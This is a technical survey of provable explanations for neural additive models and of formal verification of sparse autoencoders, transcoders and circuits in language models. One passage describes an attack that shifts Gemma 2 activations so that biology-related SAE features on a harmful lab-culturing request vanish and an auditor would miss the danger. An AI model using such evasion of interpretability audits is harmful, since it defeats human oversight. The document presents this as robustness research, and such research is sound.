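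Checking a proposed set of features takes a verification query, whereas for a problem in NP the choice of features alone would be a short certificate. According to *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024), problems in Σ₂ᴾ would be in NP if a program could get the answer to every such query in a single step.

For general neural networks, finding a cardinally minimal explanation is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in the class Σ₂ᴾ. A polynomial number of queries to an NP solver therefore cannot always be enough, unless several complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are the same. The hardness result alone does not establish that the search needs exponentially many queries in the worst case, although papers in this field often draw that conclusion. No shortcut is known that works for all networks.

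### A shortcut for neural additive models

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, show that the search becomes much easier when the score is a sum of one-feature functions. The drop for feature i is then

fᵢ(xᵢ) − the lowest value of fᵢ in the allowed range,

as long as the model predicts the class with the higher score. For the other class, rises take the place of drops.

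If a sufficient explanation fixes feature A and frees feature D, which has a larger drop, swapping the two reduces the total drop, so the new explanation is also sufficient. Among explanations of a given size, the one that frees the features with the smallest drops is therefore at least as safe as any other. The task is then to sort the drops and find how many of the smallest fit within the margin.

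Each fᵢ is a small network, so its exact minimum may be hard to compute, but sorting requires only bounds. The algorithm starts with a range for each minimum and uses the verifier to check whether fᵢ stays above the middle of that range. Either result halves the range. For example, if one feature's drop is between 0.1 and 0.5 and another's is between 0.3 and 0.7, either could be larger. If one halving narrows these ranges to 0.1–0.3 and 0.5–0.7, the second drop must be larger. The algorithm handles all features in parallel and often needs only three queries per feature.

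The method then uses binary search to decide how many features to free. It first tries freeing about half of them, starting with those with the smallest drops, then tries more if the verifier confirms the prediction and fewer if not. With 23 features, five queries to the whole model are enough. The published pseudocode for this step returns the features with the smallest drops, which are the ones to free. A correct implementation would return the remaining features as the explanation.

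Bassan and colleagues describe their algorithm's query count as logarithmic, while a later paper by some of the same researchers calls it linear, because the two descriptions count different queries. The number of queries to the whole model grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number of queries to one-feature networks grows in proportion to the number of features. For 23 features, the algorithm might make five queries to the whole model and 69 to one-feature networks, whereas greedy deletion makes 23 to the whole model. If each feature has its own processor, the waiting time for the one-feature queries depends only on how often the algorithm has to halve a range.

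That number depends on how close together the drops are. The smallest gap in the experiments was about 10⁻⁸, and narrowing a range of length 1 to that size takes 27 halvings. In the worst case, the gap can be as small as the digits of the stored weights allow, and the number of queries is then at most proportional to the size of the model's file, which is the linear bound.

### Shorter explanations, and what sampled plots miss

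Bassan and colleagues compared their algorithm with greedy deletion on three data sets, using 50 inputs for each. One greedy version tried the features in a fixed order, and the other started with those to which the output was least sensitive.

| Data set | Features | New algorithm | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
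| CREDIT | 20 | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (credit risk) | 23 | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new explanations were much shorter in most comparisons, although on CREDIT a good deletion order gave explanations almost as short. On HELOC the new algorithm was the slowest of the three. The Breast Cancer comparison probably overstates the difference in length, because many greedy runs must have stopped before trying every feature. Their average running time exceeded the 600-second limit.

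To test how far one can trust plots of a NAM's functions, Bassan and colleagues also replaced every verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The resulting explanations took only five to seven seconds and were shorter, averaging 2.7 features on CREDIT and 3.0 on HELOC. But a verifier could confirm only 31% of them on CREDIT and 25% on HELOC. The short lengths were a warning sign, since no sufficient explanation can have fewer features than a cardinally minimal one.

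Bassan and colleagues attribute the failures to peaks and dips between the samples, like the dip that the 101-point plot in the first section missed. The samples may also have missed the worst combination of feature values. If five features are free at once, 1,000 samples allow only about four values per feature, and the paper does not explain how its samples covered several free features. For a NAM, one can avoid sampling combinations by finding the lowest sampled value of each function separately and adding the results, though this could still miss narrow dips.

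A correct plot can also mislead someone who looks at only one feature. For one HELOC applicant, the plot for feature 1 suggests that this feature alone guarantees the positive prediction, but small changes in feature 15 or 18 can reverse that prediction. The explanation requires comparing how much each feature could lower the model's output with the whole model's margin.

### What changes when features interact

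The ranking works only because each feature's drop is the same whatever the other features do. Consider the score

0.5 − ab − ac − ad,

where all four features are 0 and each may rise to 1. Changing any single feature has no effect, so all four drops are zero and the ranking is useless. But if a and b are both free, they can both rise to 1 and lower the score to −0.5. Fixing a is enough to protect the prediction. A greedy search that frees a first has to fix b, c and d.

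If the formula contains other pairs of features, an explanation has to include at least one feature from every pair. Finding the smallest such set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete, so interactions between two features are enough to make the search hard.

In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study models of this kind, which they call any-order NAMs. Each model's score is a constant plus a sum of components, each a small network that receives a few features. Its order is the largest number of features in any component. They state that for some fixed order, finding the smallest explanation is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, as it is for general networks.

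The printed proof has a gap. It starts from logical formulas in which every clause has at most d variables and one clause contains all the variables. Such a formula has at most d variables in total, so a program can solve it quickly by trying every case.

The theorem is still true, and a different construction proves it for components of at most three features. One standard Σ₂ᴾ-hard problem concerns a formula whose clauses, such as "a and b and not c", are joined by "or". The problem is to decide whether some values of the variables a₁ to aₙ make the formula true whatever values the other variables take. It is Σ₂ᴾ-hard even when each clause has three variables.

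The model built from the formula has two features for each aᵢ, pᵢ for "aᵢ is true" and qᵢ for "aᵢ is false", and one feature for each other variable. All features are 0 or 1. In the input to be explained, every pᵢ and qᵢ is 1, and the other features make at least one clause true. The score starts at −½. Each true clause adds 1, and each pair in which pᵢ and qᵢ are both 0 subtracts more than all the clauses together could add.

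An explanation with at most n features must fix exactly one feature from each pair, because a pair with both features free could fall to 0 and reverse the prediction. Fixing pᵢ corresponds to setting aᵢ to true, and fixing qᵢ corresponds to setting it to false. The explanation is sufficient exactly when these values of the aᵢ make the formula true for all values of the other variables. Finding the smallest explanation would therefore solve the original problem.

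### Giving each component its own copy

Refaeli and colleagues avoid this difficulty with a stricter condition. An explanation is strongly sufficient if the prediction stays the same even when the free features can take different values in different components. Their example has three binary features, the input (1, 0, 1), and the score f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃). The explanation fixes x₁ and x₃, so only x₂ is free.

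| x₂ in f₁₂ | x₂ in f₂₃ | Score | Can a real input produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 + 3 = 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | −2 − 2 = −4 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 3 + 3 = 6 | No |

Both real inputs have a positive score, so x₁ and x₃ are a sufficient explanation, but the −4 in the third row means they are not a strongly sufficient one. Interval bounds lose precision in the same way when they treat σ(x) and σ(−x) as unrelated. This error never makes an insufficient explanation pass, so every strongly sufficient explanation is also sufficient in the ordinary sense.

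The verifier can examine each component separately. For every component and every group of its features, it bounds how far the component's value can drop when the features in that group are free to vary. A model with 22 features and a component for every single feature and every pair needs 715 bounds. A mixed-integer program then finds the smallest explanation for which the drops add up to no more than the margin.

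The algorithm solves this program twice, once with the upper bounds on the drops and once with the lower bounds. If both solutions have the same number of features, the one based on the upper bounds is a smallest strongly sufficient explanation. Otherwise, it narrows the bounds and repeats the process. The number of rounds is at most proportional to the size of the model's encoding. Refaeli and colleagues call this linear too, although each round contains many small queries and two integer programs.

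This compromise is unnecessary if the interactions are sparse. Refaeli and colleagues merge components that share features, so components on features 1 and 2 and on features 2 and 3 become a single component on features 1, 2 and 3. The merged components share no features, so separate copies make no difference and the algorithm finds a smallest explanation in the ordinary sense. In the example above, merging makes the −4 impossible. The amount of computation depends on the size of the largest merged component, because the verifier must go through 2ˢ − 1 groups for a component with s features.

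### Nine benchmarks, and accuracy against plain NAMs

Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine tabular data sets with models of order 2. The table shows the average share of features in an explanation for five of the data sets. "Best greedy" is the lower of the two greedy versions' averages on the same model.

| Data set | Strong sufficiency | Best greedy | Sparse model | Best greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
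| Adult | 25.7% | 45.2% | 19.5% | 23.7% |
| California Housing | 19.7% | 16.0% | 15.7% | 15.8% |
| COMPAS | 50.6% | 39.9% | 19.7% | 23.7% |
| German Credit | 64.9% | 73.9% | 31.3% | 54.8% |
| HELOC | 38.4% | 72.0% | 21.1% | 55.2% |

Strong sufficiency gave the shortest explanations on four of the nine data sets and was the fastest method on eight. The sparse method gave the shortest explanations on all nine and was the fastest on seven. Some of the large differences may be due to unfinished greedy runs. For instance, fixed-order greedy deletion ran out of time on 196 of 200 inputs on the German Credit model with all pairs.

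Strong sufficiency loses most of its advantage in explanation length when compared with VeriX+, a later version of the method by Wu and colleagues. VeriX+ tries to free whole blocks of features with a single query. On Adult, its explanations contained 25.5% of the features, about the same as with strong sufficiency. The main benefit of strong sufficiency there was speed, with a median of 18 seconds compared with 332 for VeriX+. VeriX+ also solved only 7,562 of 9,769 inputs.

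Explanations were longer under the stricter definition. In an exhaustive search on Diabetes and California Housing, which have eight features each, the shortest explanations averaged 0.62 and 1.26 features, respectively, and the strongly sufficient ones averaged 0.82 and 1.57.

This difference matters for one of the paper's examples. For a patient whom a model classified as free of heart disease, the algorithm returned five features: type of chest pain, resting ECG, angina during exercise, the slope of the ST segment and thalassemia status. Greedy deletion returned eight. Refaeli and colleagues used the strong-sufficiency method here, which proves only that no strongly sufficient explanation has four or fewer features. They conclude that no explanation that short exists, but an ordinary explanation might.

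They also compared the accuracy and explanations of their models with those of plain NAMs on four data sets. The results on three of these data sets show how the choice between the two kinds of model depends on the data.

| Data set | Model | Accuracy | Features in explanation | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | Plain NAM | 86.2% | 1.22 | 6 s |
| | All pairs | 88.9% | 1.57 | 72 s |
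| | Sparse pairs | 87.8% | 1.26 | 50 s |
| COMPAS | Plain NAM | 66.5% | 3.69 | 4 s |
| | All pairs | 67.4% | 6.58 | 26 s |
| | Sparse pairs | 68.0% | 2.56 | 40 s |
| Heart Disease | Plain NAM | 85.2% | 2.85 | 1 s |
| | All pairs | 85.2% | 3.79 | 131 s |
| | Sparse pairs | 85.2% | 2.46 | 183 s |

Interactions also improved accuracy on the fourth dataset, Bike Sharing. The gains in the table are at most 2.7 percentage points, with none on Heart Disease, although the abstract claims "much higher accuracy than standard NAMs". A builder should therefore train a plain NAM first and add interactions only if they improve accuracy enough to justify the slower proofs.

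Higher orders quickly become impractical. On Bike Sharing, moving from order 2 to order 4 raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the algorithm then explained only 32% of the inputs within the one-hour limit per input.

In these experiments the researchers imposed the sparse structure themselves. To see whether it also arises from data, they trained ordinary networks on Diabetes and Heart Disease, detected the most important interactions and built additive models from them. The largest merged components had three or four features, and the algorithm explained every test input. These models were about three percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks.

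### Networks made of one or two units

Neither paper covers the layout of Sun and colleagues, but their results can be applied to it. With a single unit, the output is Φ(φ₁(x₁) + … + φ_D(x_D)), and the network predicts "genuine" if this is at least 0.5. If Φ rises throughout the range that the inner sum can reach, the output is at least 0.5 exactly when

φ₁(x₁) + … + φ_D(x_D) − θ ≥ 0,

where θ is the point at which Φ reaches 0.5. This is a NAM with the constant −θ, so the ranking algorithm works without changes. If Φ falls throughout, reversing all the signs gives the same result. The inner curves can now be compared directly, as long as one measures how far each can drop from its value for the note in question rather than its whole range.

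If Φ rises and then falls, the network may predict "genuine" only while the sum stays between two limits. Freed features can then push the sum too low or too high, and a feature that can lower the sum only slightly may be able to raise it a lot. No single ranking of the features works for both limits, but an integer program with a separate constraint for each limit does. Refaeli and colleagues use the same two constraints for models that predict a number.

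Adding a second unit removes the shortcut. Each unit receives every feature, so the two units form components that overlap completely and merge into one with all D features. This hardly matters for the banknote classifier, which has five inputs and therefore only 32 possible explanations, so a verifier could check them all. With 20 inputs, there are about a million possible explanations.

Strong sufficiency still applies, but it can reject good explanations. For example, two units can compute the maximum of two numbers as ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½|x₁ − x₂|. If x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ varies between 0 and 1, the maximum is at least 0.9, so fixing x₁ is enough to keep it above 0.5. But under strong sufficiency, x₂ can take a different value in each unit. With x₂ = 0 the first unit contributes 0.45, and with x₂ = 0.9 the second contributes 0. The total is 0.45, so x₁ alone is not strongly sufficient.

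Pruning can restore the shortcut. The components no longer overlap if the remaining inner curves connect features 1 and 2 only to the first unit and features 3, 4 and 5 only to the second. A builder who wants provably short explanations should therefore penalise features that enter several units, as well as the total number of curves.

### Is a small sufficient set a good explanation?

Much of this research assumes that smaller explanations are more informative. The experiments above measure explanation length and time, but not whether people understand the model better. A reader also cannot tell from a short list of features whether a higher income would have helped or hurt, or by how much.

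A feature missing from the list may still be important. In the example with a margin of 1.0, greedy deletion returned A, B and C, although D has the largest effect. Cardinally minimal explanations have a similar problem when two features' drops are equal, because the algorithm may have to pick one arbitrarily. A proof does establish that, with the listed features fixed, no allowed change in the others can reverse the prediction. This helps an auditor who wants to know whether a sensitive attribute could have changed a particular decision, but it does not show that the model ignores the attribute for other people.

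The list also depends on ε, so an explanation is incomplete unless it states the region. On HELOC, the average explanation from Bassan and colleagues grew from 2.8 features with ε = 0.1 to 5.6 with ε = 0.5. Wu and colleagues point out that the explanation is empty if the region is so small that no change within it can reverse the prediction.

The region may also contain inputs that never occur. A box around a 20-year-old loan applicant might include 20-year-olds with 15 years of work experience. If the model rejects them, the explanation may need an extra feature just to exclude them. Amir and colleagues discuss this problem for a classifier that distinguishes pictures of 0 from pictures of 1. A set of pixels may be sufficient for every picture of those digits but fail when the remaining pixels are allowed to show parts of a cat.

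One remedy is to consider only inputs that a second model classifies as realistic. This never makes the smallest explanation longer, because the explanation has to hold for fewer inputs, but it can make that explanation much harder to find. Amir and colleagues show that the difficulty then depends mainly on the second model. Finding a minimal sufficient explanation for a decision tree takes polynomial time, but becomes NP-hard when the second model is a neural network. The guarantee also doesn't cover realistic inputs that the second model wrongly rejects.

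A rejected applicant may instead want to know what would have to change for the model to accept the application. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that, if changed, can reverse the prediction. A set is contrastive exactly when the remaining features are not sufficient. In the example with a margin of 1.0, no single feature can reverse the prediction, but D and A together can, because their drops add up to 1.1. The smallest contrastive explanation therefore has two features, while the smallest sufficient explanation has one.

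For a NAM, the same ranking finds a smallest contrastive explanation if one frees the features with the largest drops first. Refaeli and colleagues show that their sparse method can be adapted too, but strong sufficiency cannot, because a reversal that relies on different copies of a feature may not correspond to any real input. A verifier that looks for any reversal might find one that requires the applicant to be younger, so the query should allow only changes the applicant could make.

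## Verifying a readable replacement for part of a language model

A list of decisive input features explains little about a language model, because most of what interests people happens between the input words and the output. Researchers often study that part by training a sparse network to imitate one layer, then interpreting the sparse network's neurons. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use a verifier to bound how much the sparse network's output can differ from the layer's.

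### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

For each token, a transformer carries a list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every attention and MLP layer adds its output. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the list has 768 numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes this list, h, as a combination of a few features from a large catalogue:

SAE(h) = W_dec · φ(W_enc · h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h.

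The encoder W_enc scores how strongly each feature is present, the activation function φ sets most scores to zero, and the decoder W_dec adds up one fixed list of 768 numbers for each remaining feature. The GPT-2 SAE has 24,576 features. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

A transcoder has the same formula but approximates the MLP layer's output, so TC(h) ≈ MLP(h). Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders because an SAE feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes the feature hard to trace through an MLP layer. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, their transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

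The choice of φ differs between model families.

| Activation function | Rule | Output for scores (3, 1, 0.5, −2) | Models in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Keep positive scores | (3, 1, 0.5, 0) | GPT-2 |
| JumpReLU, here with θ = 0.8 | Keep scores above a trained threshold θ | (3, 1, 0, 0) | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 |
| TopK, here with K = 1 | Keep the K largest scores | (3, 0, 0, 0) | Llama 3.2, R1-Distill-Qwen |

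JumpReLU and TopK are discontinuous, which limits how closely a copy can match the original layer. With θ = 0.8, a feature's output jumps from 0 to 0.8 as its score passes the threshold. If the decoder multiplies this by 0.5, one coordinate of the copy's output jumps by 0.4. The original layer is continuous, so the copy must be wrong by at least 0.2 on one side of the threshold. More training can move or shrink the jump, but the error will still be at least half the jump's size.

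It is also doubtful how much a transcoder adds to the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures how well six Gemma 3 transcoders reproduce the slopes of their MLP layers, meaning how strongly each output responds to each input. In late layers, essentially all of the agreement came from features that amount to single neurons. A small selection of the original neurons matched the slopes better than the transcoders did, by 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This supports Cammarata's view that ordinary neurons are already fairly readable.

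### Features under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff first test whether the features survive a change of wording. They take sentences from the WikiText-2 corpus and, in each one, pick a target word with many meanings. They then replace one earlier word with a synonym, replace all earlier content words, or have a language model rephrase the sentence. They compare the 20 strongest features at the target word before and after the change using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists that share 14 features have an index of 14/26 = 0.54.

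| Model | Copy | One synonym | All content words | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
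| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These figures are averages over layers. The paper's text emphasizes drops of 73% for a single synonym and 95% for a full rephrasing, but both come from the worst layer of the GPT-2 SAE, the least stable copy in the study.

The figures are also measured at activations that may not come from any real sentence. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff record the activations of all its paraphrases and draw the smallest box around them. An attack then searches the whole box for the point where the fewest original features remain.

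The main example has the same weakness. It starts from the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online" and allows swaps such as "somebody" for "someone". On the original sentence, four of the eight strongest Gemma 2 features concern biology. The attack found a point in the box where only three of the original eight features remained in the top eight, and none of those three concerned biology. An auditor who relied on the top eight features at that point would have missed the danger. The point is close to the original sentence, but the example doesn't show that anyone could reach it by choosing different words.

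### δ-equivalence and the difference network

Stable features would not be enough to make a copy trustworthy. A copy that always displayed the same harmless features would score a perfect 1 on overlap while revealing nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also require the copy to compute nearly the same output as the layer. A transcoder is δ-equivalent to its layer on a region H if, for every h in H and every coordinate j,

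|MLP(h)ⱼ − TC(h)ⱼ| ≤ δ.

For an SAE, h itself takes the place of MLP(h). The smallest δ for which this holds is the faithfulness gap.

A single neuron can illustrate how to bound the gap between a layer and its copy from above and below. GPT-2's MLP layers use the activation function GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Suppose a layer computes GELU(z), its copy computes ReLU(z), and z lies between −2 and 2. At z = 1 the outputs are 0.841 and 1, so the largest gap is at least 0.159. Any other input an attacker tries in this range also gives a lower bound.

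An upper bound requires a proof. GELU lies between −0.17 and 1.95 on this interval and ReLU between 0 and 2, so they differ by at most 2.17. Subtracting 0.5z from both functions first gives a tighter bound. The remainders lie between 0 and 0.95 for GELU and between 0 and 1 for ReLU, so the difference is at most 1. The largest actual difference is 0.170, at z = ±0.75.

Ladner and Althoff apply the same idea to whole layers. They build a difference network that runs the layer and its copy side by side and subtracts the outputs, so the linear parts that the two share cancel before the verifier bounds the rest. After replacing each feature's activation function with a line and an error range, they multiply the encoder, the slopes and the decoder into a single 768 × 768 matrix, which avoids storing the copy's 24,576 hidden values. For GPT-2, this cuts time and memory by a factor of about 32. The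 verifier then tries successive values of δ to narrow down the smallest one it can prove. A typical sentence and layer took 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

For the GPT-2 SAE at layer 1, the certified gap is typically below 1, about as large as the changes that paraphrases cause in the residual stream. The gap grows in later layers and is generally larger for transcoders, which have to imitate a computation rather than return their input. The lower bounds from attacks also rise with depth, so a weak verifier cannot fully explain the growth. But δ is an absolute error, and the residual stream is a running sum whose entries can grow from layer to layer. Dividing δ by the typical size of the entries would show whether the relative error also grows.

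The activation function again affects how tight the bounds are. A ReLU's error range shrinks to zero as the box around its threshold shrinks, but a JumpReLU's range is at least θ whenever the box contains the threshold. With TopK, whether a feature stays on depends on all the others. The verifier sorts the features into those that are always among the top K, those that never are, and those it can't classify as either. The table shows median results for layer 1 of Llama 3.2, whose SAE has 131,072 features and keeps the top 32.

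| Paraphrase | Undecided features | Gap is at least | Gap is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| All content words | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Rephrased | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

In the last row, the verifier can decide almost no features, and the upper bound is ten times the lower bound. ReLU is therefore the better choice for a copy that will be verified.

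### Training the copy to be verifiable

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 SAE at layer 6 with the set-based method of Koller and colleagues, which penalises the size of the enclosure that a verifier computes. This reduced the certified gap by about 90% and the average number of active features from 74 to 14, although the training did not directly reward sparsity.

After retraining, the median certified bound on the copy's error is still about 50. The box of paraphrases for a typical test sentence extends 0.69 from its centre in its widest direction, so the bound is about 70 times larger than the variation the copy is supposed to withstand. Much of the bound is probably ordinary reconstruction error. In a separate test with boxes of radius 0.01, which are almost single points, retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30. Retraining thus seems to make the copy less accurate at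 the sentence itself but reduce variation around it.

The paper adds that retraining shrinks the volume of possible errors by a factor of about 10⁷⁷⁹. This is mostly the same result as the 90% reduction, which is a factor of about 10, raised to the power of 768, the number of dimensions.

### How many features provably stay

The verifier's bounds also show which features must stay among the strongest. Suppose an auditor reads the top two features, and over the whole box A's score lies between 5 and 6, B's between 3 and 4.5, C's between 2 and 4, and D's between 0 and 1. No other feature can reach A's lowest score, so A always stays in the top two. B may drop out, because A and C can both exceed B's lowest score of 3. In general, a feature provably stays in the top K if fewer than K others can reach its lowest score.

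This test proves survival for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features at layer 6 of GPT-2, even after retraining. The true number may be higher, because the test assumes that every rival can reach its maximum at the same time, which may never happen in the model.

Ladner and Althoff reply that the model itself is fragile. Replacing a single word with a synonym changes GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases, and a faithful copy of a fragile model should change its features too. This is a reasonable defence of the copy, but it doesn't establish how much of the instability comes from the model. If the features changed just as much in the 79% of cases where the prediction stayed the same, the model's fragility would be a poor explanation. Ladner and Althoff do not report the overlap separately for the two groups.

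### Missing features

Even a faithful copy may lack an important feature. Ladner and Althoff warn that a catalogue with too few features may never represent an unsafe concept, so an auditor would not see it. They suggest that a gap that stays large despite training is a sign of too few features.

A small gap does not rule out a missing feature either, because δ-equivalence allows an error of δ in every coordinate at once. A copy could omit a feature that adds 1 to each of GPT-2's 768 coordinates, which is a vector of length √768, or about 28, and still be 1-equivalent. A δ of 50 allows much larger omissions. Builders who already know which concept to look for could check for it by comparing δ with the size of the signal that carries it.

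The catalogue also depends on the training run. Ladner and Althoff cite work showing that SAEs trained on the same model and data learn different features, and that SAEs of randomly initialised models get automatic labelling scores about as high as those of trained models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability across random seeds, duplicate features and dead features that never activate among the known failures of SAEs. Two equally faithful copies can therefore give an auditor different lists of features, much as two networks with the same output can have different curves.

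### Why the proofs don't yet join up

Each of these proofs covers one layer and applies only when the activations entering that layer lie in a certain box. Ladner and Althoff obtained this box by running paraphrases through the model. It contains the activations of those paraphrases but is not guaranteed to contain those of other sentences.

To prove a result for the whole model, the verifier would have to start from the set of allowed word changes, compute an output box for the first block, and check that it fits inside the box assumed for the second block, and so on through the last block. If every output box fits, the single-layer proofs combine into a proof for the whole model. At present the boxes don't fit, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the box used for the SAE is about five times too small.

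Enlarging the box would greatly increase the certified gap. In the tests with boxes of equal radius in every coordinate, going from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the median certified gap from 320 to 51,200 for the original SAE and from 95 to about 18,000 for the retrained one. These values are coarse because the search doubles δ until a proof succeeds, but an increase of more than a hundredfold would make the result useless. A larger box also produces a larger output, which the next block's box has to contain. Ladner and Althoff suggest giving the verifier more time and, above all, retraining the model's own blocks so that their outputs vary less.

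A statistical guarantee already covers complete models. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the rest of the model run as usual. With high probability, the original model's average loss is then at most the sum of

- the patched model's average loss on test data,
- the average change in loss caused by the reconstruction,
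- a correction for features that did not occur in the calibration data, and
- a margin for the limited number of test samples.

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, 10,000 test sequences gave a bound of 7.9 bits per token, compared with 17.0 for random guessing. Testing the model directly gives a tighter bound of 5.5 bits but no information about the SAE. The guarantee applies only to the average, so the reconstruction can still fail badly on any particular sentence.

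In this study, later layers were easier to certify, the opposite of what Ladner and Althoff's depth results suggest. However, Ladner and Althoff measure the largest error in any coordinate of the activations, while Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measure the average effect on the model's predictions. No number of test samples would have been enough for certification at layers 4 to 16 of Llama. With the reconstruction at layer 4, the patched model and the original had the same most likely next token in only 0.8% of cases. This may be partly because the test applied a TopK rule to every SAE, whether or not it had been trained with one. Results for GPT-2 Small differed little between layers.

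### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers can look for a circuit, a part of the original network that produces the behavior by itself, instead of training a copy. They test the circuit by fixing everything outside it at constant values, called patching, and checking whether the output stays nearly the same. Most methods check this only on sample inputs.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier for this check and define two guarantees. A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance of the full network's for every input in a region. It is patching-robust if the same holds when the parts outside the circuit take any values that inputs in a region can produce. As with the difference network, the verifier receives the network and the circuit side by side and bounds the distance between their outputs.

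The search for a small circuit works like greedy deletion of input features, with components in place of features. But adding a component can break a circuit, whereas fixing more input features can never make an explanation insufficient. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network with two binary inputs and six components. The network combines the components' outputs by exclusive-or, which returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Component 1 returns x₂, components 2 and 3 both return x₁ and so cancel each other, and the other three also cancel out, so the network returns x₂.

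| Circuit | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | x₂ | Yes |
| Components 1 and 2 | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | No |
| Components 1, 2 and 3 | x₂ | Yes |

Greedy search can get stuck at the three-component circuit because removing any one component breaks it, even though component 1 alone is enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit has to be both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of two reachable activation patterns is also reachable. The last condition is hard to meet, since activations in one layer normally depend on those in earlier layers.

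They tested the method on small image networks like those used in the verification competition. The components were neurons in the networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and convolutional filters in the networks trained on the other data sets.

| Data set | Size of sampled circuit | Size of proved circuit | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
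| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

All the proved circuits are robust by construction, but adding at most three or four components was enough to turn a circuit that usually failed into one with a guarantee. The results for patching were similar. Of the circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their average, between 33% and 63% were patching-robust. Sampling took less than a second per circuit, but the verifier needed up to 50 minutes for input-robustness even on these small networks, so the method is far from usable on a language model.

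*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does work on GPT-2 Small, but it gives a different guarantee, which covers changes in the examples used to find the circuit. The method runs an existing search many times, deleting each example with probability p in each run, and keeps a component only if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. With high confidence, these decisions stay the same after any r insertions, deletions or replacements of examples, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5.

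The resulting circuits for language tasks had up to 80% fewer connections than those from the ordinary search and were at least as accurate. The guarantee covers only stability, so a mistake that the search made on every subset of the examples would also be certified.

### Does understanding a network shorten the proof?

If someone understands how a network works, a proof about it should need fewer calculations than running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this idea, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can check all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, and on average the models were right on 99.92% of them.

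Gross and colleagues worked out how the models find the largest number. Attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, and the model copies the number that receives the most attention. Even in a hard case such as (63, 62, 62, 62), the 63 receives 3.4/6.4 of the attention, or slightly more than half. The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies that use this understanding to different degrees. Each strategy gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the model, and they measure a proof's length by its number of arithmetic operations.

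| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out shared variables | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof works because a model of this type that is right on certain simpler inputs must also be right on all their mixtures. It takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third takes another 16 times fewer operations but loses 25 more points.

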